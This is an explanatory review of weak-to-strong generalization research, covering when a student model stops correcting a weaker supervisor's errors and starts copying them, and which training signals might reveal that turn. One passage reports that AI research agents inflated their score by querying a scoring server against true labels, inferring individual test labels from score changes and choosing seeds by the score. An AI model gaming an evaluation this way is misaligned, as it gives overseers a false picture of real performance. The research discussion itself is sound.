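# Detecting from training signals when a model stops correcting its supervisor

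## Correcting a supervisor and copying its errors

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine learning model learns a task from the answers of a less reliable supervisor, either a person or a smaller model, and becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Researchers study this effect because people may have to train AI systems on work that people cannot judge well, such as very long and complicated computer programs. In some experiments, the model first outperforms its supervisor but then picks up the supervisor's mistakes as training on the same answers continues. Observing this change directly requires the correct answers, so someone who has only the supervisor's answers needs another sign of it in quantities that training already produces.

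In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, Qwen-1.8B, judge whether proposed answers to multiple-choice science questions from the SciQ dataset were correct. They then trained a larger model, Qwen-14B, on those judgments. (The numbers give each model's size in billions of adjustable parameters.) On test questions, the small model was right 83.8% of the time and the larger one 88.6%. Another copy of Qwen-14B, trained on correct judgments, reached 93.5%. The first copy therefore beat its supervisor by almost five points, although its training data presented the supervisor's mistakes as correct judgments.

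### Training on weak labels

Both Qwen models had already gone through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one task, each labeled with the desired answer. For each example, the training program computes a *loss*, a number that is high when the model's prediction is far from the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. The usual loss for such tasks is cross-entropy, which for a definite label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. An *epoch* is one pass through all the training examples. Because long training can make a model worse on new examples, practitioners often use *early stopping*, in which they score the model at intervals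 on a separate validation set and keep the version with the best score.

In weak-to-strong training, the *student* model is trained only on *weak labels*, which are the supervisor's outputs, including its errors. The loss therefore measures the student's distance from the supervisor, not from the truth. Suppose the supervisor marks a wrong answer as correct. A student that gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.9 is right but has a loss of 2.3, while a student that gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student can give the right answer (*correction*) or the supervisor's wrong answer (*copying*), and lowering the loss moves it from correction towards copying.

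The standard measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student model after training on true labels. In the SciQ case, PGR is 4.8 divided by 9.7, or about 49.5%. PGR is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse. PGR is a net figure. The student got 114 of every 1,000 SciQ questions wrong, but how many of those errors are copies of the supervisor's 162 errors, and how many are new mistakes on questions the supervisor got right, can't be determined from that total.

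The balance between correction and copying can also shift during training. The *turn* is the point after which increased copying lowers the student's true accuracy. The turn may not be visible in the loss, which falls both when the student learns the task and when it learns the supervisor's errors.

To see directly when a student stops correcting its supervisor and starts copying the supervisor's errors, an observer would track the student's predictions on the *supervisor-wrong subset*, the examples that the supervisor labels wrongly. Identifying these examples requires true labels. The *disagreement subset* can be identified without them. Before training on weak labels begins, the experimenter records the student's prediction for each example and keeps the examples where it differs from the weak label. Some of these disagreements are the student's mistakes, which the weak labels correct.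 The subset also misses some supervisor errors, because the student already made the same errors before this training. A student that moves towards the weak labels on the disagreement subset may therefore be learning the task, copying errors, or both.

### The original experiments

The set-up and the measure come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They wanted a present-day stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves, so they had a small model supervise a large one. All their language models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

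For the language tasks and reward modelling, they split the data in half, fine-tuned the small supervisor model on the true labels of one half, and used its predictions on the other half as weak labels. These labels were soft, meaning they included the supervisor's probabilities and not only its most likely answer. For chess, they used separate samples of 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor and the student, and the weak label was the supervisor's single most likely move.

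| Task | What the model predicts | Training of the student | PGR after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two labels, for example whether an answer is correct | 2 epochs, with early stopping by weak labels | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | 5 epochs, no early stopping | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
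| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | 1 epoch, no early stopping | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% |

Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to the practical worry, and it gave the poorest results. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies by predicting which ones people would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

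Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes. This is less impressive than it may appear, because PGR measures improvement over the supervisor and ignores what the student could do before fine-tuning. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues also tracked true test accuracy during training. On reward modelling, accuracy typically rose throughout when the student was only somewhat larger than the supervisor. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

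The student gets worse within the first epoch, when it has trained on each example at most once. It must therefore be learning regularities in the supervisor's errors that carry over to examples outside the training set, rather than memorising particular examples over repeated passes, which is what "overfitting" usually suggests.

To measure the fall, Burns and colleagues compared the student at the end of training with the student at its best point, which they could find only by checking against true labels. They call this cheating, because nobody could do it in the situation of interest. Stopping at the best point raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling. On the language datasets, it gained about 15 points over the end of training and about 10 points over early stopping by weak labels, so stopping by weak labels recovered only about a third of the loss.

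These are points of PGR, not accuracy. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 percentage points of accuracy apart, 5 points of PGR equal one point of accuracy. The best value on a noisy curve is also likely to be partly luck. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason, and luck may also explain some of the 5 points on reward modelling. But that figure is a median over all pairs of models, including pairs of similar size in which accuracy typically did not fall, so it probably understates the fall when the models differed greatly in size.

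When a student starts copying its supervisor's errors, and whether it does so at all, depends on the kind of error. In a further experiment, the team made several sets of labels with identical accuracy but different mistakes. One set came from a real weak model. They made the others by flipping some of the true labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, or according to the ceiling model's confidence. With the real weak model's errors, the student often improved for a period and then learned the errors. It started copying much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts, which is an easy pattern to learn. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout. Findings about random label noise may therefore apply poorly to a supervisor whose mistakes follow a pattern.

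Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case, adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer so that the model could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002. They warn that future models may find human errors similarly easy to reproduce.

In principle, more data does not stop a student from copying its supervisor's errors. With unlimited weakly labelled examples, they argue, a student that simply fits the labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. Results from related settings give this some support. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites work on distillation, the training of one model on another's output, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a small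 synthetic problem in which a student with 20,000 weakly labelled examples generalized well early on, then declined with further training. Neither result concerns a large pretrained model trained by a weak supervisor.

### How much students agree with their supervisors

Burns and colleagues also measured copying using *agreement*, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Agreement can be measured without true labels, but interpreting it requires them. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 examples and a student agrees with it on 80, at most 70 of those agreements can be on correct labels, so the student must have copied at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 errors. We could not conclude this from the agreement rate without also knowing the supervisor's accuracy.

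After plain fine-tuning, the students' agreement with the supervisor was consistently high on all three tasks, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. By the arithmetic above, the students had copied some of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students, however, copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to fit the weak labels and were trained without early stopping in this comparison. Agreement with the supervisor fell as the student grew, and the trend was strongest on the subset where the supervisor was wrong. This is an example of *inverse scaling*, in which a larger model does worse at what it is trained to do. The trend persisted when the team measured cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers.

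Inverse scaling is consistent with the earlier finding that accuracy falls during training precisely when the student is much larger than the supervisor. Inverse scaling compares students of different sizes, while the fall compares one student with itself at an earlier step. A large student can copy more errors at the end of training than it did at its peak and still copy fewer than a small student does, so low agreement measured only at the end of training is not evidence that accuracy never turned downward.

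In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they differed more from the supervisor. They compared 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement two accurate models would show by chance. The result is a correlation across tasks and does not concern the course of training, but it suggests that much of the improvement comes from examples on which the two models disagree.

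### The auxiliary confidence loss

If copying lowers accuracy, one remedy is to give less weight to the weak label when the student confidently disagrees with it. Burns and colleagues did this with an *auxiliary confidence loss*:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own hardened answer)

CE stands for cross-entropy. The hardened answer is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, using a cut-off that splits each batch in half. Over the first 20% of training, the weight α rises from zero to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

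The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of the weak label and the student's own rounded prediction. Suppose the weak label gives a probability of 0.8 that an answer is correct, while the student predicts 0.3, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.2. Plain fine-tuning would raise the student's prediction towards 0.8, whereas the blended target lowers it towards 0.2, further in favour of the student's original judgement that the answer is incorrect.

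On the language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also lowered agreement between student and supervisor, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. On a task with two possible answers, that can happen only if the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors.

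With the confidence loss, accuracy still fell, but by less. For large gaps, stopping by true labels instead of weak labels raised PGR by 15 points under plain fine-tuning and by roughly 5 with the confidence loss.

The method strengthens the student's confident mistakes along with its confident corrections. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for the smaller students, and it raised average PGR only to 0.046 when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer. More conventional ways of constraining a model, including stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), produced no significant improvement.

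Later results for the confidence loss are uneven. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) includes it as a baseline, with GPT-2 as the supervisor. The loss reached a PGR of 61% on SciQ and 27% on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, but −11% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Plain fine-tuning had a positive PGR on all three.

### What later work confirmed

The basic effect has held up well. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It worked with 25 language datasets, four of which were uninformative because every model was almost perfect on them. On the remaining 21 PGR was positive throughout. (The group scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, instead of by accuracy.)

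EleutherAI found much less support for the remedies. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group points out that this does not contradict Burns and colleagues, who had also seen little effect with gaps in this range. Relabelling the training data with the finished student and training a fresh copy on the new labels brought no consistent improvement over two rounds. It also did not help to drop the roughly one tenth of examples on which a simple classifier, built on the student's internal activations, disagreed most with the weak label.

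None of this tests the shift from correcting a supervisor to copying its errors. EleutherAI stopped training its students early based on weak labels and compared their final scores, so its results confirm that students beat supervisors but don't show how accuracy changed during training.

Shi and colleagues address copying more directly. Besides SciQ, they used two sets of math problems, GSM8K (school level) and the harder MATH, where the student learns from worked solutions. On GSM8K, with Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B, the supervisor scored 74.8%, the student 75.2% and the ceiling 80.36%, a PGR of only 7%. They attribute the poor result to overfitting on wrong labels. To test this, they had the supervisor solve each problem ten times and kept only those where its most frequent answer appeared often enough. With a threshold of 70%, PGR rose to 99%.

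The improvement is good evidence that unreliable labels were holding the student back, but weaker evidence that the student turned from correcting its supervisor to copying its errors. Shi and colleagues report accuracy only after two epochs of training, so the student may have been more accurate earlier and then declined, or it may never have been more accurate. Filtering also changes which problems the student trains on. On MATH, the strictest filter, which kept only problems with ten identical answers, lowered PGR to −13%. Shi and colleagues attribute the harm from heavy filtering to the loss of hard and varied problems. On GSM8K, the supervisor and ceiling are less than six points apart, so a one-point change in accuracy moves PGR by about 18 points.

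In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same design with a newer student in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, training Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and the best PGR they reached was 0.23. This is consistent with the low figures that OpenAI's team found for reward modelling three years earlier. Wen and colleagues focused on final PGR and did not examine whether accuracy had peaked sooner.

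Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead varied how much pretraining the student had, using hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models saved at successive stages. Students beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. A student apparently needs prior knowledge of the task before it can correct its supervisor, and the paper's theory accordingly predicts an early improvement that levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

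Many groups have confirmed that students can outperform their supervisors, but there is less evidence that students' accuracy falls during training. The 2023 curves are still the main direct evidence of this fall in large language models, and they come from models and a preference dataset that OpenAI has not made public.

### Why ordinary validation does not settle the matter

The usual defence against overfitting is to hold back some labelled examples as a validation set and stop training when the score on them drops. This works when the validation labels are right, or when their errors are random. In weak-to-strong training, the validation labels come from the same supervisor as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. A student that has learned a pattern in those errors will reproduce it on the validation set, so its validation score will go up.

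If a supervisor makes 162 errors on a validation set of 1,000 SciQ questions, a student might correct 100 of them at one point in training and only 50 later, while its other answers stay the same. Its agreement with the validation labels would rise by five percentage points, and its true accuracy would fall by five. Early stopping would choose the later, worse version, because validation against the supervisor's labels cannot distinguish learning the task from learning to imitate the supervisor. It can still detect a student that has memorised individual labels, which may be why stopping by weak labels helped somewhat on the language datasets.

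*Trusted labels*, a small set known to be right and kept out of training, would solve the problem wherever someone can obtain them. EleutherAI concluded from its own inconsistent results that even when a student happens to generalize as intended, someone has to verify it with a signal more reliable than the supervision that trained it. But the supervisor may be the best judge available. Trusted labels would then exist mainly for questions that are easy to check by other means, and success on those is unreliable evidence of success on the rest. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that PGR was usually lower, and sometimes negative, when the test data differed from the training data.

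Researchers can also easily rely on true labels without meaning to. Wen and colleagues gave the same problem to a team of AI agents, which reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat preferences. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels. Some agents used the scores to choose among random seeds, and some worked out the labels of individual test examples from changes in the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried the agents' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model. Anthropic suggests that the limits of an early trial may explain this. Even so, the agents reached 0.97 through a search that scored every attempt against true labels, which a developer whose best labels come from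 the weak supervisor cannot do.

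## Why correction comes first and copying later

Whether a student first learns the task or its supervisor's errors depends on which lowers the training loss faster. Explaining why the student corrects first and copies later therefore mostly means explaining why it usually learns the task faster than the errors.

### Shared patterns before individual errors

The oldest version of the argument comes from research on label noise, where experimenters replace some of the correct labels with random ones. A large neural network can fit even completely random labels, but only by memorising examples more or less one at a time. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks treat real data the same way. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000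 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right and others wrong consistently across starting points. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance. Some real examples seem to be easy because they share patterns that the network learns within the first epoch.

Training times supported the same conclusion. Enlarging the dataset increased the time needed to fit noise much more than the time needed to fit real data. A new real example mostly repeats patterns the network has already learned, but the network has to memorise each new random example from scratch.

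In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly changing 40% of the labels. The classifier first learned to predict the true class, even for many of the mislabeled photographs. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels.

They then proved that the same sequence occurs in a simple linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, so it is not peculiar to deep networks. Each example contributes its input to the gradient, weighted by the predicted probability minus the label. At the start, the weights are all about the same size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of learning. As the classifier improves, its predictions approach the correct labels, so the weights shrink on correctly labelled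 examples and grow on wrongly labelled ones. The wrong labels eventually dominate the gradient, and with enough training the classifier fits all of them.

The growing weight of the wrong labels does not by itself produce copying. Suppose there are two possible labels, 600 of 1,000 examples have the right label and 400 the wrong one, and the student has learned only one feature, which indicates the true class. When the student gives the true class a probability of 0.5, the right labels push that probability up with a total weight of 300 and the wrong labels push it down with a weight of 200. The two sides balance at a probability of 0.6, where each has a weight of 240 and the student still answers all 1,000 examples correctly.

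To copy the 400 wrong labels, the student needs a further feature that distinguishes those examples from the other 600. When the errors are random, only the incidental details of each example distinguish them. Liu and colleagues' theorem accordingly assumes that the inputs have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples, which is enough for the student to memorise the wrong labels. A weak supervisor's errors usually share a pattern, which the student can also learn.

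This helps explain why the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied errors much sooner when the errors fell on the longest prompts. Prompt length is a simple feature that separates the wrong labels from the right ones. The early-learning argument therefore holds for a weak supervisor only if the patterns in the supervisor's errors take longer to learn than the task, which is often true but not guaranteed.

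### Repair and erosion in language-model agents

*Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of the two rates in language models. It studies *on-policy distillation*, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training moves its probabilities at each step towards those the supervisor assigns in the same situation. Unlike in weak-to-strong training, the supervisor (usually called the teacher in distillation research) was a larger model from the same family and started out far better at the tasks. The students still overtook their supervisors, but then lost much of their lead.

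| Success on 274 simulated household tasks | Gemma student (E4B) | Qwen student (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 16.5% | 11.6% |
| Supervisor | 68.9% (31B model) | 80.0% (27B model) |
| Student at its best | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Student at the end of training | 73.7% | 80.7% |

The tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which a model must follow instructions such as heating an apple and putting it on a table. Zhong and colleagues compared 11 runs, including several variants of the method, and in nine of them the student's score rose above its supervisor's and then fell. On a set of simulated science experiments, however, the Gemma student finished at its best score, 53.9%, without reaching its supervisor's 61.1%.

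The proposed explanation is that two effects run at the same time. *Repair* raises the probability of useful actions that the student had rarely chosen. *Erosion* lowers the probability of actions that worked for the student but that have a low probability under the supervisor. Both were visible in the apple task. By the fifteenth update, the Qwen student's probability of going to the microwave had risen from about 0.0001 to 0.87, and it began to complete the task. Over the same period, its probability of then heating the apple, which was already the right action, fell from 0.82 to 0.58. The supervisor gave that action a probability of only 0.076.

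Erosion began well before the peak. Zhong and colleagues took actions from successful attempts at update 11 and selected those that the supervisor strongly disfavoured. By update 15, about 83% of these actions had lost at least half their probability, yet the overall success rate had risen from 52.1% to 86.1%. The student was already copying the supervisor's poor judgements, but its score improved because repair added successes faster than erosion removed them.

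After the Qwen student's peak, repair continued but erosion became faster. The changes between successive checkpoints add up to gains equivalent to 85.7 tasks and losses equivalent to 100.7. The net loss of 15 tasks out of 274 accounts for the student's fall of just over five percentage points. Among successful actions recorded near the peak, the mean probability of those the supervisor strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates, while the mean probability of those it supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89.

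The team examined 25 tasks that the Qwen student solved at its peak but not at the end. In each successful attempt, they found the action whose probability later fell the most. The supervisor disfavoured 92% of these actions, and 22 of the 25 lost at least half their probability within five updates. In nearly every case, the probability had halved by the checkpoint at which the student first failed the task. Because the team selected the largest falls, some fall was bound to appear, so the comparison with tasks the student kept solving is more informative. In those tasks, the largest fall was typically sevenfold, compared with 41-fold in the lost tasks. Final success also rose when the team stopped training the student towards the supervisor on successful actions that the supervisor disfavoured, which is better evidence that erosion caused the decline.

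The losses were concentrated on tasks where the supervisor was unreliable. On tasks the supervisor never solved, the Qwen student's success rate fell by 27.4 percentage points after the peak and the Gemma student's by 22.1, while both stayed near their peak on tasks the supervisor always solved. Success also peaked at different times on different kinds of task. The Gemma student's success on tasks that involve examining an object peaked at 74.2% at update 15 and ended at 28.0%. On tasks that involve heating or cooling something, its success peaked at update 30 and held steady. The overall score therefore combines several separate rises and falls, some of which began long before its single peak.

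### A model with two decisions

Zhong and colleagues also give a small mathematical model of the process. A task requires two decisions, and the student has to get both right. For either decision, let p be the student's probability of choosing correctly and q the supervisor's. Training reduces the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's:

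KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The student produces p from a score z, which can be any real number, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small change in z therefore changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Differentiating the KL divergence with respect to p gives (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), and multiplying by p(1 − p) leaves:

dKL/dz = p − q

The gradient is the student's probability minus the supervisor's. Whenever the student is more confident than the supervisor, training lowers the student's confidence, whether or not the choice is correct. The cross-entropy loss has the same gradient because it differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that does not depend on the student. The formula therefore also applies to a student that learns from a weaker supervisor's labels.

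If training moves z against the gradient at a rate λ, the probability changes over time as:

dp/dt = λ p(1 − p)(q − p)

Zhong and colleagues set q to 0.83 for both decisions so that the supervisor succeeds 68.9% of the time (0.83 × 0.83), as the Gemma supervisor did. The student starts out strong on the first decision, with a probability of 0.99, and weak on the second, with a probability of 0.10, so it initially succeeds 9.9% of the time. The rate λ is 0.025 for the first decision and 1 for the second.

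At the start, the weak decision's probability rises by about 0.066 per unit of time, while the strong decision's falls by about 0.00004, which is roughly 1,700 times slower. The chosen rates account for a factor of 40. The rest arises because p(1 − p) is very small when the student is almost certain, and because the strong decision begins much closer to the supervisor's level. Solving the equation shows that the weak decision reaches 0.80 after about 16 units of time, whereas the strong one takes about 770 to fall to 0.90.

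In between, the student combines its own strength with what it has learned from the supervisor. Success peaks at 82.0%, close to 0.99 × 0.83, then declines towards 68.9% as the first probability approaches 0.83. The training loss falls throughout because both probabilities move steadily towards the supervisor's, so it doesn't show when success begins to decline.

In this model, the student always overshoots the supervisor if it starts out better at one decision, worse at the other and less successful overall, and if it adjusts the weak decision faster as both approach the supervisor's level. When q is the same for both decisions, the last condition only requires a larger λ for the weak one. A student that starts at or below the supervisor's level on both decisions never overtakes it.

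The model shows that the explanation is coherent, but it does not predict the timing. Zhong and colleagues chose the rates for illustration and did not estimate them from their experiments. Those rates produce a long plateau near the peak, but in the experiments useful actions lost two-thirds of their probability in five updates. The model also treats the decisions as independent, whereas in a real network an update for one decision changes the parameters behind all the others.

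### When a turn occurs

Theoretical work on weak-to-strong generalization gives a more general answer, although for much simpler models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The supervisor and the student differ only in size. The student trains on the supervisor's answers to every possible input, so it has no individual examples to memorise. It can still beat its supervisor, but only if training stops early; otherwise it ends up with the supervisor's error.

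*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time in the same setting. The supervisor's function is a sum of components, and by time t the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each one, where the rate ψ varies by component. The simple components that make up the task have high rates. Much of the supervisor's error lies in more complex components with low rates, near the limit of what the supervisor can represent.

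A two-component example shows how this produces a turn. Let the truth consist of one unit of component A. The supervisor is too small to represent it exactly and has learned 0.8 of A plus 0.4 of an irrelevant component B. Its squared error is 0.2² + 0.4², or 0.20. If the student learns A at a rate of 1 and B at a rate of 0.01, the formula gives the following values:

| Time | Student's squared error against the truth | Student's squared distance from the supervisor (training loss) |
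|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0 |

The true error is lowest at about time 7 and rises almost fivefold afterwards, while the training loss falls to zero.

In the example, the student gets no information about the 0.2 of component A that the supervisor failed to learn, so even if training stops at the right moment, the student's squared error cannot fall below 0.04, the square of the supervisor's error. Oliveira and Paquette show that this limit holds generally in their setting when the truth has a total size of one, and that a well-timed student comes close to it if the truth consists of components of a single complexity. If part of the truth is too complex for the supervisor to represent at all, stopping early may bring only a modest improvement. These results rest on an approximation that Oliveira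 and Paquette checked by simulation but did not prove for this network.

When the truth has both simple and complex parts, the best time to stop training for one part may be the wrong time for another. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the student takes so long to learn a small, complex part of the truth that it copies some of the supervisor's error on the main part. Ignoring constants, a supervisor error of 0.001 would allow a student error of about 0.000001 if either part stood alone, but only about 0.00001 with both present. Similarly, different kinds of household task peaked at different updates.

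Experiments with language models support the claim that students end up copying their supervisors. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students larger than their supervisors trained on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens of supervisor output (a token is a word or part of a word). With enough tokens, the larger students' loss rose back to the supervisor's level. The experiments compare runs trained on different amounts of data, so they do not show when an individual run would have switched from correcting to copying.

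The amount of data alone can decide whether the student copies or corrects its supervisor, regardless of training time. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses linear models in which the student and the supervisor have the same number of parameters, p, and the student always trains until it fits its weak labels exactly. With at least p labels, the student can recover all of the supervisor's parameters and becomes an exact copy. With fewer, it retains only part of what the supervisor learned, mainly in the directions along which the inputs vary most. It loses some of what the supervisor got right and some of the supervisor's error, and it beats the supervisor if it loses more of the error.

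Whether that happens depends on how unevenly the inputs vary. If they vary equally in all directions, truth and error shrink together and the student gains nothing. Suppose the variance of the i-th direction is i^(−α) and m grows in proportion to p. The student then beats its supervisor for any m below p when α is between 1 and 2, but only if m exceeds a certain fraction of p when α is between 2 and about 2.4. In a second model, the student has more features than the supervisor, and either its number of features or its number of labels can be the limiting factor. If the number of features is the limit, extra labels help.

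Within a single epoch, training time and the number of labels seen increase together, because each step brings new labels. The decline that Burns and colleagues saw within one epoch of reward modelling could therefore reflect longer training, more information about the supervisor, or both. Comparing repeated passes over a small set of labels with one pass over a large set would help separate these two effects.

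*From Linear to Nonlinear* finds that the effects of data and training time interact. In its setup, the supervisor can use only easy features, so it has to guess on examples that contain only hard ones. It uses the easy features to correctly label examples that contain both kinds. The student can learn the hard features from those examples and then correct the supervisor's wrong guesses on the examples with only hard features.

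In simulations, the supervisor's test accuracy was 85.1%. A student with 75 weak labels fitted them all and did about as well as the supervisor, while a student with 2,000 clearly outperformed it without early stopping. Only the student with 20,000 labels rose to almost 100% accuracy and then fell. The paper's explanation resembles that of Liu and colleagues. With abundant data, the student learns the useful features quickly, the correctly labelled examples lose their weight in the gradient, and the wrong labels start to undo what it has learned about the hard features. With less data, the student fits much of each label through the random noise in that example, so the examples' weights in the gradient stay more even.

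The proof covers the early success but not the later decline, which appears only in the simulations. A test on modified images of handwritten digits provides weak evidence at best. The student's accuracy was 1.4 percentage points below its supervisor's with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. But accuracy varied between runs by more than a point in every case, and by almost four points with 500 labels.

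All of this assumes that pretraining has given the student some knowledge it could lose. Yao and colleagues examined the student's starting point in a simulation where the truth is a direction in a high-dimensional space and pretraining determines how closely the student's initial direction matches it, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A student that started at 0.1 never beat its supervisor in 2,000 steps. Students that started at 0.7 or above soon did, then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level. This drift appears only in the simulation and is not part of their theorem.

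Roughly the first 15 of 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B had too little pretraining to beat their supervisor. But Yao and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of each frozen model, for one epoch, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model would later switch from correcting its supervisor to copying it.

A student's advantage over its supervisor does not always depend on stopping training early. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that a student can beat its supervisor because its pretrained features suit the task better, or because it has a more suitable penalty on large parameters. The penalty applies throughout training and keeps the student from matching the supervisor exactly, so the student may never switch from correcting to copying, however long training lasts.

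### What should be visible during training

None of these explanations gives a reason to expect the overall training loss to rise at the turn. But where the student learns the task much faster than the errors, the loss should fall steeply at first and then slowly. In the two-component example, it falls from 0.80 to 0.139 by time 7, when the true error is at its lowest, and then takes more than ten times as long to lose most of the remainder. A bend in the loss curve might therefore show that the turn is near. However, a student that has finished the easy part of a task and started on the hard part would produce the same bend, and in Oliveira and Paquette's mixed example the student learns the hard part and the errors at the same time.

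If the early-learning argument is right, correctly labelled examples should have low losses and wrongly labelled ones high losses once the student has learned the shared patterns. If the high losses then begin to fall, the student may be fitting the errors. But difficult examples with correct labels also have high losses, which should fall as the student learns. In label-noise experiments, researchers can tell the two groups apart because they know which labels they changed.

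If Zhong and colleagues are right, the student's probability should fall for answers that it favours and the supervisor does not. In the household tasks, this probability began to fall while overall success was still rising. That is encouraging for a monitor, since a useful warning has to come before success stops rising. But the team looked only at actions from successful attempts, which it could identify because the simulation reported the outcome. Without that information, the same fall in probability could mean that the supervisor was correcting the student's mistakes.

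When data is abundant, *From Linear to Nonlinear* suggests tracking the share of weak labels the student fits. In its simulation, the student at its best matched almost all the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones, so its agreement with the training labels was close to the supervisor's accuracy of about 85%. Any large increase beyond that had to come from copying errors, but an observer would again need to know the supervisor's accuracy to recognise it. The warning would also come late in tasks where the student, like the household agents, starts copying some errors before it has learned everything the supervisor gets right.

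If the number of labels determines whether a student corrects its supervisor or copies it, the student's training curve may not show the change from one to the other. In the active-bottleneck model, the student always ends up fitting its training labels perfectly, whether it becomes better than the supervisor or identical to it. These outcomes differ only on new inputs, where a student that outperforms its supervisor still gives different answers. Those differences disappear once the student has enough labels to reproduce the supervisor exactly. An observer could check for this by training several students on different numbers of labels and comparing each with the supervisor on new inputs.

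Several of these signs could raise a false alarm about a student that starts poorly, like the one that began at 0.1 in Yao and colleagues' simulation. The supervisor's answers are better than that student's own, so the student improves by moving towards them.

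## Loss and agreement where student and supervisor differ

A student's agreement with its supervisor can rise because the student is learning the task or because it is copying errors. When a question has only two possible answers, a short calculation shows how the total hides the difference. Let s be the supervisor's accuracy, c the student's rate of agreement on examples the supervisor gets right, and e its rate of agreement on examples the supervisor gets wrong. With two answers, a student that rejects a wrong label must be right, so:

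agreement = sc + (1 − s)e

accuracy = sc + (1 − s)(1 − e)

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student accepts 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Agreement is then 0.785 and accuracy 0.845. If agreement later rises to 0.80, either of two changes could be responsible:

| | c | e | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
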